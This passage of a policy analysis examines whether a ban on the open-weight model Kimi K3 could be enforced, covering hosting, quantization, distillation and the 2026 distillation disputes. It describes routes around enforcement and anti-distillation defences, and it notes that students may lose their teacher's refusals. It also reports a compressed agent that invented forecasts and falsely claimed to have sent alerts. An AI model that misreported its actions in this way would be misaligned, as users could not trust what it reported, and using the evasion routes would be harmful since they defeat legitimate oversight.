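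This gives an enforcer a company to deal with. A service that offers K3 by name knows which model it runs and takes payment from its customers. Ollama is American, so a court order or regulation could make it remove K3 within days. Its customers would lose access at once, even if the weights stayed on Hugging Face. Someone who has downloaded a pirated film, by contrast, can keep watching it after the site that supplied it closes.

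NTIA said in 2024 that legal tools work better on large, heavily used models. That applies far better to K3 than to the open models of the time, which were much smaller. NTIA's report covered models from about 10 billion weights upwards. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes up about 5 GB, so many of the models covered could run on ordinary gaming computers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had told the agency that some smaller models carried similar risks and that controlling their spread would be much harder, if not impossible.

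Renting bare machines, on which the customer loads the weights, is harder to police than using a finished service. Lambda, an American cloud company, publishes instructions for running one copy of K3 across 16 rented accelerators. Featherless gives the median rental price of an H200 as $4.29 an hour, so 16 of them cost about $69 an hour, or roughly $3,300 for 48 hours. A company that needs K3 all year would pay about $50,000 a month, but the price would not be much of an obstacle for a criminal group that needs it for a few days.

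An order could require cloud companies to stop customers from loading a banned model. The companies could check large downloads from known addresses and compare stored files with the published weights. They could also ask who is renting 16 accelerators and why, as banks ask about large cash deposits. Customers who encrypted or altered the files would be harder to catch. A cloud company that inspected every customer's data would also lose the hospitals and banks that chose open weights for confidentiality.

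### Ways around the hardware barrier

*Foreign hosts.* An American order doesn't bind a company in Beijing or Singapore, and Moonshot sells access to K3 directly. A government could tell its own firms not to buy from Moonshot, and most would obey. To stop individuals, it would have to block the service's addresses or payments, and people already get around such blocks to watch foreign television. Foreign hosts rely heavily on American chips, however. Moonshot ran some of its tests of K3 on the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under export controls. It also tested K3's ability to write code for accelerators from another, unnamed vendor, and says it chose K3's 4-bit format for compatibility with a broad range of hardware. A ban on using American chips for the model would therefore make foreign hosting more expensive but might not end it.

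*Running from disk.* A computer with too little memory can read the experts from its disk as it needs them. Posters in the discussion on Moonshot's page describe Colibri, a program that does this. One reports 0.3 tokens a second with GLM 5.2, a smaller model than K3, and another says that an old media computer with 32 GB of memory could run K3 at 0.05 tokens a second and give several responses a day. Such slow speeds are plausible, because a good consumer disk reads about 7 GB a second, so the 26 GB of experts for one K3 token would take nearly four seconds to read even if everything else were already in memory. At 0.05 tokens a second, the computer would write 4,320 tokens a day, which is enough for several short replies but not for K3's long reasoning. A 20,000-token response would take more than four and a half days. This might suit someone who can wait days for the answer to one important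 question, but it is too slow for writing software or running a business.

The hardware needed for a given ability can get cheaper even as the machines get more expensive, because developers keep making small models that can do the work of larger ones. Epoch AI credits the progress of models that run on gaming cards to several causes: open models have grown about as fast as closed ones, developers have trained small models on the outputs of stronger ones, and newer cards can hold larger models. The price rises of 2026 mean fewer people can afford the cards, but developers can still improve the models that fit on them.

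In Epoch's comparison, the average lag was about a year or less on all four measures. A government that relies on hardware costs to keep an ability from the public may have little more time than that, even if K3 itself never runs on an ordinary computer.

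## Estimating how far the model can be compressed

The machines priced above hold models at about 4 bits per weight. Halving that would roughly halve the memory, so K3 would need about 8 linked desktop machines instead of 16. The reduction matters to an enforcer only if the smaller version can still do whatever made the model worth suppressing.

### How quantization works

Software that quantizes a model splits the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128, and stores one number, the scale, for each group. It divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each whole number by its group's scale to get an approximate weight back.

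Suppose a group has four weights: 0.70, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.14. Four bits can represent 16 values, which is enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight should become 7, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing the others by 0.10 gives −3.2, 0.8 and 1.4, which round to −3, 1 and 1. Two bits leave only −1, 0 and 1, so the scale has to be 0.70. The crudest method uses one bit for each weight's sign and gives every weight in the group the same size, 0.31, which is the average of their absolute values.

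| Original weight | After 4 bits | After 2 bits | After 1 bit (sign only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| −0.32 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.31 |

At 4 bits the group of four weights is still recognisable, but at 2 bits three of them are rounded to zero. qtum, a Hugging Face user who publishes compressed versions of Kimi K3, tried formats this crude and found the model unusable.

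The usual format for the "1-bit" files that people actually use takes the weights eight at a time and replaces each set with the nearest match from a list of 2,048 patterns. Storing a position in that list takes 11 bits, or about 1.4 bits per weight, and the scales bring the total to 1.56 bits per weight.

Better methods also control where the errors fall. One widely used method rounds a column of weights, then adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error. Other methods use more bits for some weights than for others. In qtum's version of K3, the experts, which make up 93 per cent of the weights by size, get about 1.5 bits per weight, while most of the rest gets 4 to 6. The part that chooses which experts to use stays unrounded, because a mistake there sends a token to the wrong experts.

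### Why a program cannot be treated this way

A program is a list of instructions. Changing one bit can turn an "add" into a "jump" or point the computer to the wrong place in memory, and the program may crash. People can compress a program like DeCSS only with a method that restores every bit. Pirates can shrink a game by re-encoding its videos and music at lower quality, but they have to leave its code intact.

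A model computes its scores by adding up huge numbers of products, each a weight times an input. Rounding makes some weights slightly too large and others slightly too small, so the errors mostly cancel. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, every input is 1, and rounding moves each weight by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction. The total is typically off by about 3, compared with 500 if every error were as large as possible and in the same direction. Rounding changes the output only when the two best candidates for the next token had nearly equal scores.

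Music compression relies on a similar tolerance. CD audio takes 44,100 samples a second at 16 bits each on two channels, or 1,411 kilobits a second. An MP3 at 128 kilobits a second is 11 times smaller. This shrank a four-minute song from 42 MB to about 4 MB and cut its download time over a telephone modem from an hour and forty minutes to ten minutes. Without this compression, Napster's users would have had little to trade. MP3 encoders also round numbers in groups that share a scale, and they round most coarsely where louder sounds hide the error from the ear.

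A listener can judge an MP3 setting once and trust it for most songs, and an error in one second of music does not damage the next. A language model, however, generates each token from the ones before it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *QDA*, a paper from MIT and Nvidia, that one different token can change the rest of a model's reasoning and its final answer. So a compressed model can do well on one-line answers and badly on long ones.

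### What the measurements say about Kimi K3

People who compress models usually report three numbers:

- *Next-token agreement.* Both versions get the same text, and the tester counts how often they rank the same token first.
- *KL divergence.* This compares the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible next token. If the full model gives two tokens 70 and 30 per cent, and the compressed one gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.02. Identical predictions score 0.
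- *Perplexity.* This measures how well one model predicts real text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction scores 1.

Unsloth has published all three for its versions of K3. The last row comes from Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide, which reports tests of a newer format on an unnamed large model whose other figures match K3's.

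| Size | Average bits per weight | Next-token agreement | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (full) | 4.5 | 100% | 0 | 1.46 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90% | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84% | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 79% | 0.56 | 2.58 |
| 466 GB | 1.3 | 66% | 1.11 | 4.49 |

Agreement of 79 per cent overstates the compressed model's quality, because many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word. A version that misses a fifth of all tokens probably misses a larger share of the hard ones.

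The table also shows only how far each version has drifted from the original, and a changed answer can still be right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses the word "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a test score can stay level while many answers change. KL divergence tracks flips well and is a fair guide to ability too. When Li and colleagues compared 44 pairs of compressed models, the model with the lower divergence was also the more accurate in 82 per cent of the pairs.

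Unsloth makes the files it measures, so outside checks are valuable. qtum ran the full model and Unsloth's 594 GB version on the same machine with the same Wikipedia text, and measured a perplexity of 1.35 for the full model and 1.88 for Unsloth's version. qtum publishes a competing version and had no reason to favor Unsloth's, so the file clearly still works as a language model. But the test used only about 6,000 tokens, and predicting Wikipedia text is very different from completing a day's programming.

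qtum then deleted 64 of K3's 896 experts, which cut its own version from 579 GB to 540 GB with no measurable rise in perplexity. It chose the experts that did the least work on a sample of code, English and Chinese. The work is very uneven: in one layer, the busiest expert handled 57,948 tokens of the sample and the idlest handled 52. An expert that is idle on Wikipedia might still matter for virology, and qtum warns that compression can sacrifice subjects that are rare in the sample. An assessor therefore can't infer from a good Wikipedia score that a dangerous speciality has survived, or that it hasn't. Someone who wanted to keep that speciality could put more of it in the sample.

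Even the 594 GB version needs about 610 GB of memory, or five of the 128 GB desktop machines. Five machines cost much less than 16, but few households own that many.

### Where small versions break down

Qwen3.8-27B takes up 54.7 GB at 16 bits per weight. Unsloth offers a 9.83 GB version, labelled 2-bit, and a 6.2 GB version, labelled 1-bit, which agrees with the original on the next token about 72 per cent of the time. The two files average about 2.9 and 1.8 bits per weight, because some parts are stored at higher precision than the label suggests. Either would fit on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory.

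Unsloth decided that next-token agreement was a poor guide to real use because it checks one prediction at a time. It devised a test in which the full and compressed versions each write 32 tokens, always choosing their top-scoring token. The score reflects how often the compressed version still matches the full one. The 300 prompts come from programming tasks, mathematics, long documents and other sources, and none were used to prepare the files. The 9.83 GB version scored about 25 per cent, and the next size down scored under 10 per cent.

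Longer outputs match the original less often because each token is another chance to disagree. If a version agreed with the original 77 per cent of the time, and disagreements were independent, it would match 32 tokens in a row about once in 4,300 attempts. One of Unsloth's smaller versions has 77 per cent agreement and scores 8 per cent on the 32-step test. That is still low, but far more often than once in 4,300, presumably because disagreements cluster in difficult passages.

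Unsloth advises against using the smallest versions as agents, meaning models that call tools such as a web search or a program and act on the results. It reports that they get stuck in loops, fail to call tools or call them without stopping, and that only "general knowledge is retained" after heavy compression. They can still answer very short factual questions.

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, independently found the same kind of cliff. He tested three small models, with 7 to 11 billion weights, on 67 tasks in Polish that mostly required weather tools, compressing each model in six stages.

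| Model | Tasks passed at 8 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion weights | 81% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron, 7 billion | 45% | 46% | 15% |
| PLLuM, 8 billion | 19% | 22% | 1% |

When compressed to 2 bits, the largest of the three models failed 64 tasks. In 37 of those, it answered without calling any tool, and nearly always made up a temperature or forecast or falsely claimed to have sent an alert. It often copied the example sentence in its instructions, which gave the weather in Kraków. Its sentences were still fluent, so someone who only chatted with it could miss the damage.

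Factual knowledge holds up better under compression, but it still degrades when the compression is heavy enough. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports results for the older Mixtral 8x7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The full model takes 96.8 GB and scores 68 per cent. With its experts at 3 bits, it takes 19.3 GB and scores 65, but at a uniform 2 bits it takes 13.1 GB and scores 43. Allocating the bits more carefully raised the score to 50 at the same size.

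### How a 1-bit model can still pass agent tests

In November 2026 Unsloth reported results that seem to contradict its own advice. Its 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 65.8 per cent of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 69.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench, where agents use a computer's command line. A 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 54.0 and 68.3 per cent on the same tests.

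Unsloth's warning was about a model with 27 billion weights, while the results are for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion in its main part alone. Larger models probably have more redundancy, which lets rounding errors average out, and Unsloth says its lowest-bit formats work well on large models. Unsloth also used a newer method in November, which it says gives 10 to 15 per cent higher accuracy than other versions of the same size.

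The compressed DeepSeek model did lose some performance. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* gives DeepSeek's own DeepSWE score for the September release as 74.2. That is about 8 points higher than the score of Unsloth's compressed version. Unsloth compressed the October update, which DeepSeek says is better, so the real loss may be larger. However, the two companies may have run the test differently.

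The tests also measure different things. The 32-step test penalises any departure from the original model's wording, even a harmless one, whereas an agent benchmark checks whether the finished work is correct. An agent that makes a mistake can often see the error message and try again.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage those second chances can hide, even at 4 bits. The researchers ran Google's Gemma-4-31B as a telephone company's customer service agent, at 16 bits and at 4 bits. The share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have nearly doubled, from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent. Its final score fell only from 66.7 to 65.4, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls in each conversation. When the researchers recalculated the scores with only two failures allowed, the gap widened from 1.3 points to 16.7. Compression made the model's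 existing kinds of mistakes more frequent but introduced almost no new ones. Qwen models that rarely called nonexistent tools at 16 bits were mostly unharmed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in coding agents. Rounding four models' weights to 4 bits made the files about 3.4 times smaller without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Before compression, the smallest model solved 17 problems over three runs without testing its code, and 10 after testing and revising it. One 4-bit version of that model solved none without testing and 25 after testing and revising. However, the test could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy, since even the best model solved only 14 per cent of the problems. After compression it solved 11 per cent, a loss of roughly a fifth of its successes.

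The number of attempts a user gets can matter as much to an assessor as the number of bits. A criminal who uses a compressed model to look for flaws in software on his own computer can let it fail a hundred times, so compression mainly slows him down. An attacker inside a company's network, where one wrong command might raise an alarm, is more like the agent that is allowed two errors.

### How low the limit goes

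The independent results suggest that most models lose little accuracy when compressed to 4 bits per weight. Li and colleagues compressed GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion weights, to fit on one accelerator instead of two. Three 4-bit versions kept 96 to 98 per cent of the 8-bit version's accuracy. Prejzner's models remained usable at 3 bits but not at 2. Below 3 bits, how well a model works depends heavily on its size and on the skill of whoever compresses it.

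That skill is improving. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an "error wall" at 3 to 4 bits for the common methods, which round each weight separately. The researchers' method tries different roundings and learns which combination best preserves the model's calculations. They started from Unsloth's 2-bit file for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and raised its average score on three tests from 50.0 to 56.3 in the same file format. They also applied the method to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Any limit measured today is therefore likely to fall, and someone who saves a file now may be able to compress it further, with less damage, in a year.

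Automated tools also reduce the labour. In Li and colleagues' system, an AI agent designs the compression for each new model. Its designs beat the best public recipe by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points on average. Each search used 64 hours of accelerator time, which costs a few hundred dollars at a few dollars an hour.

### Why the saving is shrinking for the largest models

Compression used to shrink models a lot because developers published their weights at 16 bits. Many now do much of the rounding before release. Moonshot rounded the weights of K3's experts to 4 bits during the later stages of training, so the model learned weights that work after rounding. Running K3 at 4 bits therefore loses no quality, but leaves less room for further compression.

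| Model | Published mostly at | Published size | A very small version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 bits | 54.7 GB | 6.2 GB | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 16 bits | 4.9 TB | 397 GB | over 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 bits | 1.56 TB | 594 GB | 62% |

Like Moonshot, DeepSeek releases weights already stored at low precision. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide lists the model's files at 511 GB, with the experts at 4 bits and nearly everything else at 8. For the earlier V4-Flash, Unsloth lists a lossless version at 162 GB, a 4-bit version only 7 GB smaller, and a 3-bit version at 103 GB. Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen model is an exception to this practice.

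The 594 GB version of K3 is about nine times smaller than the model would be at 16 bits, close to what MP3 achieved. Moonshot did the first three and a half times of that compression before release, without losing quality, so the smaller saving since then does not make K3 harder to run than it would otherwise have been. The minimum size does help enforcers, because 2.8 trillion weights still take more than 400 GB at about 1.2 bits per weight, the lowest format Unsloth has tried on large models.

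### Does the ability survive at a size people can run?

An assessor can divide a computer's available memory by a model's number of weights to see how many bits each weight can have. The gaming card in Epoch AI's estimate has about 23 GB for weights. That gives Qwen3.8-27B 6.8 bits per weight, more than it needs to work as an agent. A model with 100 billion weights would get 1.8 bits, at which it may still give short factual answers, but tool use is doubtful. K3 would get 0.07 bits. No method that keeps even a rough value for every weight could compress it that far, so better rounding will not make K3 fit on a gaming card. The card's owner would have to run K3 slowly from disk or use a smaller model trained to imitate it.

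When the estimate is between about 1 and 3 bits per weight, arithmetic cannot show whether an ability survives compression, so someone has to test the compressed file. If the worry is hacking, testers should give the model whole tasks with real tools, record how many it finishes, and repeat the test with fewer failures allowed. If the worry is dangerous facts, short expert questions match the threat more closely, and a version that is useless as an agent might still answer them. The test is only worth doing on a file small enough for machines that the people of concern own or can rent.

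## Judging whether abilities can be copied without the file

People who cannot run Kimi K3 at home can still get some of its abilities through distillation, in which a developer collects K3's answers to questions and trains a small model to write similar ones. The small model contains none of K3's weights, so it would still work if an enforcer deleted every copy of K3. Judging a ban therefore requires knowing how much ability passes to the small model and who can still query K3.

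### From questions to a new model

Developers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. A typical project has four steps:

1. Choose questions on whatever the student should learn, such as mathematics problems or faulty programs to repair.
2. Put them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its written reasoning if that is visible.
3. Throw out the bad answers. Software can do much of this by checking a result against the known one or by running the code.
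4. Fine-tune an existing small model on the rest, so that it learns to write what the teacher wrote.

The student starts as a working language model. Someone has already paid to train it in grammar, facts and some programming, so the remaining cost is low. At Moonshot's price for K3, 100,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each would cost $30,000 in total. At about four bytes of text per token, they would fill 8 GB, roughly 1/200 of K3's own size.

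### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer. For example, a teacher that labels photographs might score one picture 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". The usual conversion turns these scores into probabilities of 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 per cent. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 2 first gives 69, 25 and 6 per cent. These softer probabilities give the student a clearer signal that this dog looks much more like a wolf than a car, which the label "dog" alone leaves out.

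Training then lowers this quantity:

loss = (1 − a) × error on the correct answer + a × T² × KL divergence between the teacher's and student's softened probabilities

Here T is the temperature, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct label. KL divergence measures disagreement, and people also use it to judge compressed models. The T² factor compensates for softening, which reduces the teacher's effect on the student's weights.

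In one experiment, researchers trained a student model on images of handwritten digits with every 3 removed. The student learned from the probabilities of a teacher model that had seen 3s, and these showed which other digits looked a little like a 3. The student guessed 3 too rarely at first, but after the researchers corrected this bias, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

Most distillation of language models now uses collected text instead:

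loss = average of −ln(probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote)

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training uses only the token the teacher chose, not the alternatives. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal the probabilities that the classic form of distillation needs. He prefers the term "synthetic data" for training on the text. Someone who has the teacher's weights can compute all the probabilities and use either form.

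### What students have gained

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six student models it had trained on about 800,000 examples. It built four of the students on Qwen models. The sizes below come from the formula at 4 bits per weight. The scores are DeepSeek's own, on AIME 2024 (an American mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (a science test) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

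| Model | Size at 4 bits | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The largest student in the table kept about nine tenths of R1's mathematics score in a file one twenty-first of the size, small enough to fit on a gaming card. No compression method could have made R1 that small. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, and it scored only 47 per cent in mathematics. The smallest student scored little better in science than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

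In 2025, the s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 accelerators, or about seven accelerator-hours, which would cost about $30 at the rental price Featherless gives for a similar chip. The model went from solving 8 of the 30 AIME problems to solving 17, with the help of a trick that made it think for longer. A thousand examples are too few to teach competition mathematics from nothing, so the Qwen model must already have known most of it. The examples taught it to reason at length before answering.

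*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows the same dependence on the student model. It trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on reasoning from three commercial models. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, while training on only questions and answers raised it to 3.4 per cent. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the reasoning raised its score from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent, while questions and answers alone raised it to 11 per cent. The student mostly did not learn the harder material. The starting scores are suspiciously low for a model of that size, so part of the gain probably came from learning to write out steps.

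The student's ability can improve even without any change to its weights. In *D-Skill* (2026), a strong model compares the teacher's and student's attempts at the same tasks and writes instructions for the student. The instructions closed 75 to 95 per cent of the gap between student and teacher on spreadsheet work, chess puzzles and a simulated household. For those tasks, an enforcer would have to suppress a page of advice in ordinary English.

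### Where students fall short

Distillation appears to make a student model more reliable on problems it could already solve, more than it enables the student to solve new ones. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports tests of a method in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. On every benchmark, the trained student succeeded less often on its first try than the untrained student had when allowed many tries. In two of the comparisons, the students lost the ability to solve 11 and 22 problems and gained the ability to solve only 3 and 9. Smaller students stayed further below the teacher. When they reasoned at length, the students with 1.7 and 0.6 billion weights became about 15 and 25 percentage points less likely to mark a final answer.

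Larger students don't always gain more, however. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching the teacher's probabilities raised a 0.6-billion-weight student's score on a test of olympiad problems by 4.3 points. A 4-billion-weight student gained nothing in mathematics, though it had solved only 48 per cent of the problems beforehand, and an 8-billion-weight student lost a point. These studies used small students and particular training methods, so they don't set a general limit. DeepSeek got much better results with students of 14 and 32 billion weights.

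Distillation sometimes makes the student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found gains in most configurations, but on some tasks at least one student fell below its starting point. Lambert has seen this happen unpredictably with particular teachers and calls distillation a research problem. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that reporting a single retained score hides such losses, and calls the student a "lossy projection" of its teacher.

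The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student may gain its teacher's abilities without its safety measures, including its refusals. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, in its own research, a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either, because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. The company gives no scores for this, and it has a commercial interest in alarm about distillation. If the finding is right, a closed model's owner can't keep dangerous abilities out of students just by having the model refuse dangerous questions.

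### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded when it published its article.

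Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He estimated that the other two companies' exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3, and thought they could meaningfully improve a model. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

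The numbers then grew. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies. Its counts cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
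| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures overstate the number of training examples. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies. Outsiders can't check the attributions, which rest on Anthropic's records, but the American government supports the general charge. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of 23 April that described deliberate industrial-scale campaigns by entities mainly based in China. On 8 September, the NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity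 agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper by the time of publication. Anthropic, which later named SenseTime among the seven companies, agrees that distillation is legitimate when the teacher model's owner permits it. EconoTimes points out that none of the disclosures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

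### How far an owner can keep a model from teaching

The owner of a closed model can refuse customers, cap how much each one uses and hide the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning measurably weakens a student, meaning a model trained on the closed model's output. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and the second 71.8. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on hacking and defence tasks for its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that both groups of students began from the same base model, and that those trained on exact reasoning generally beat those trained on summaries and final answers. Even the weaker student in Anthropic's test is a capable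 programmer, so an owner who hides the reasoning but sells answers is still supplying some training material.

Both companies say that their newest defences work. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a fall in harvested data of around 90 to 99 per cent. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also bans thousands of connected accounts in a week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

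A cut of 90 to 99 percent may still leave enough exchanges to copy a model's abilities. It would have left between 1.5 and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on 800,000 examples. The remaining exchanges would be less useful if they were mainly summaries, and collecting them would take more time and money. The defences seem likely only to delay a large company, but they could stop a small group that couldn't cope with losing its accounts every week.

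Distillers can also switch to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to distill Fable, Anthropic's best public model, after safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. An ability found only in closed models is therefore about as well protected as the least protected model that has it.

The defences also have drawbacks for the models' owners. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and that its filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. In June the company apologised for a hidden safeguard against suspected distillation, and WinBuzzer (2026) reports that it now visibly sends such requests to a weaker model. O'Shei objects that customers need to read a model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. Lambert thinks complete prevention is nearly impossible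 while companies sell access to outside developers, and he expects all the leading companies to keep selling it.

### Filming the screen and rewriting the program

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its weights file, much as filming a cinema screen copies a film without the studio's file. The recording loses detail and sound quality, and a student model usually falls short of its teacher. The recording contains only that film and is legally still that film, so a studio can have it removed under the same law as a perfect copy. A student model, however, can answer questions that nobody put to the teacher, and its developer can go on training it. It may even become better than the teacher. Lambert credits distillation from the larger Claude Opus for much of the period when the smaller Claude Sonnet was Anthropic's best model.

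Rewriting a program from its observed behaviour is a closer comparison. The British company World Programming wrote software that could run programs made for SAS, a statistics package, by studying the manuals and watching what SAS did, without seeing its source code. In 2012 the European Union's highest court ruled that copyright does not protect what a program does. In the United States, a jury found in 2015 that World Programming had broken the licence and obtained its copy of the software by fraud, and the judgment came to $79 million. SAS won that money because of how World Programming got access, and World Programming's program remained a separate work.

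A company may have legal claims if a rival trains a student model on the answers of its closed model. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, sorts these claims into copyright, breach of contract, and torts and other statutes. Copyright is a poor fit because it protects human authorship, and the model wrote the answers. A contract binds the customer who agreed to it, but not a stranger who later downloads the student model from a hub.

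A legislature can try to close this gap by extending a ban to distilled models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill, which would keep models from ten Chinese companies out of the Department of Defense, along with "derivative models", including ones made by distillation. That widens the usual meaning of "derivative", since a distilled model contains none of the original model's weights. The section is not yet law, and applying it would require evidence of which model another was distilled from, which is harder to get than a matching file. That evidence would be easier to get from defence contractors, who can be made to say where their software came from, than from anonymous uploaders.

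### When the teacher's weights are public

Nobody can block queries to an open-weight teacher model. Anyone who runs it can see its full probabilities and complete reasoning without an account, and people who can't run it can buy answers from whichever host is cheapest. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allowed distillation, and within a month Hugging Face had published R1's worked solutions to some 220,000 mathematics problems. Developers could have kept training student models on that collection even if every copy of R1 had disappeared that spring.

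A closed model's abilities can also spread when someone releases the weights of a model trained on its outputs. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models. If the accusation is true, people who have never had access to Claude can now distil a model that learned from it, without usage limits or monitoring. Each round of distillation probably loses some ability, but Anthropic can't take back what has already been copied.

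The timing of an order therefore matters more for abilities than for files. R1's six students came out on the same day as R1, so suppressing R1 after its release could not have prevented them. For K3, an assessor can look for students on the hubs and test the best small ones in the same way as a compressed file. If none is good enough yet, an order that removes K3 from hosting companies would make the next student more expensive to train, but it would not affect the answers people have already saved.

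## Recognising modified copies

An order against Kimi K3 would name one model, but enforcers would also find copies with other names, sizes and contents. Software can often link a modified copy to the original because the copy still contains the original's weights, at least in altered form. Comparing files can't show that a model was distilled from Kimi K3, because a distilled model contains none of the original's weights.

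### How software recognised songs and films

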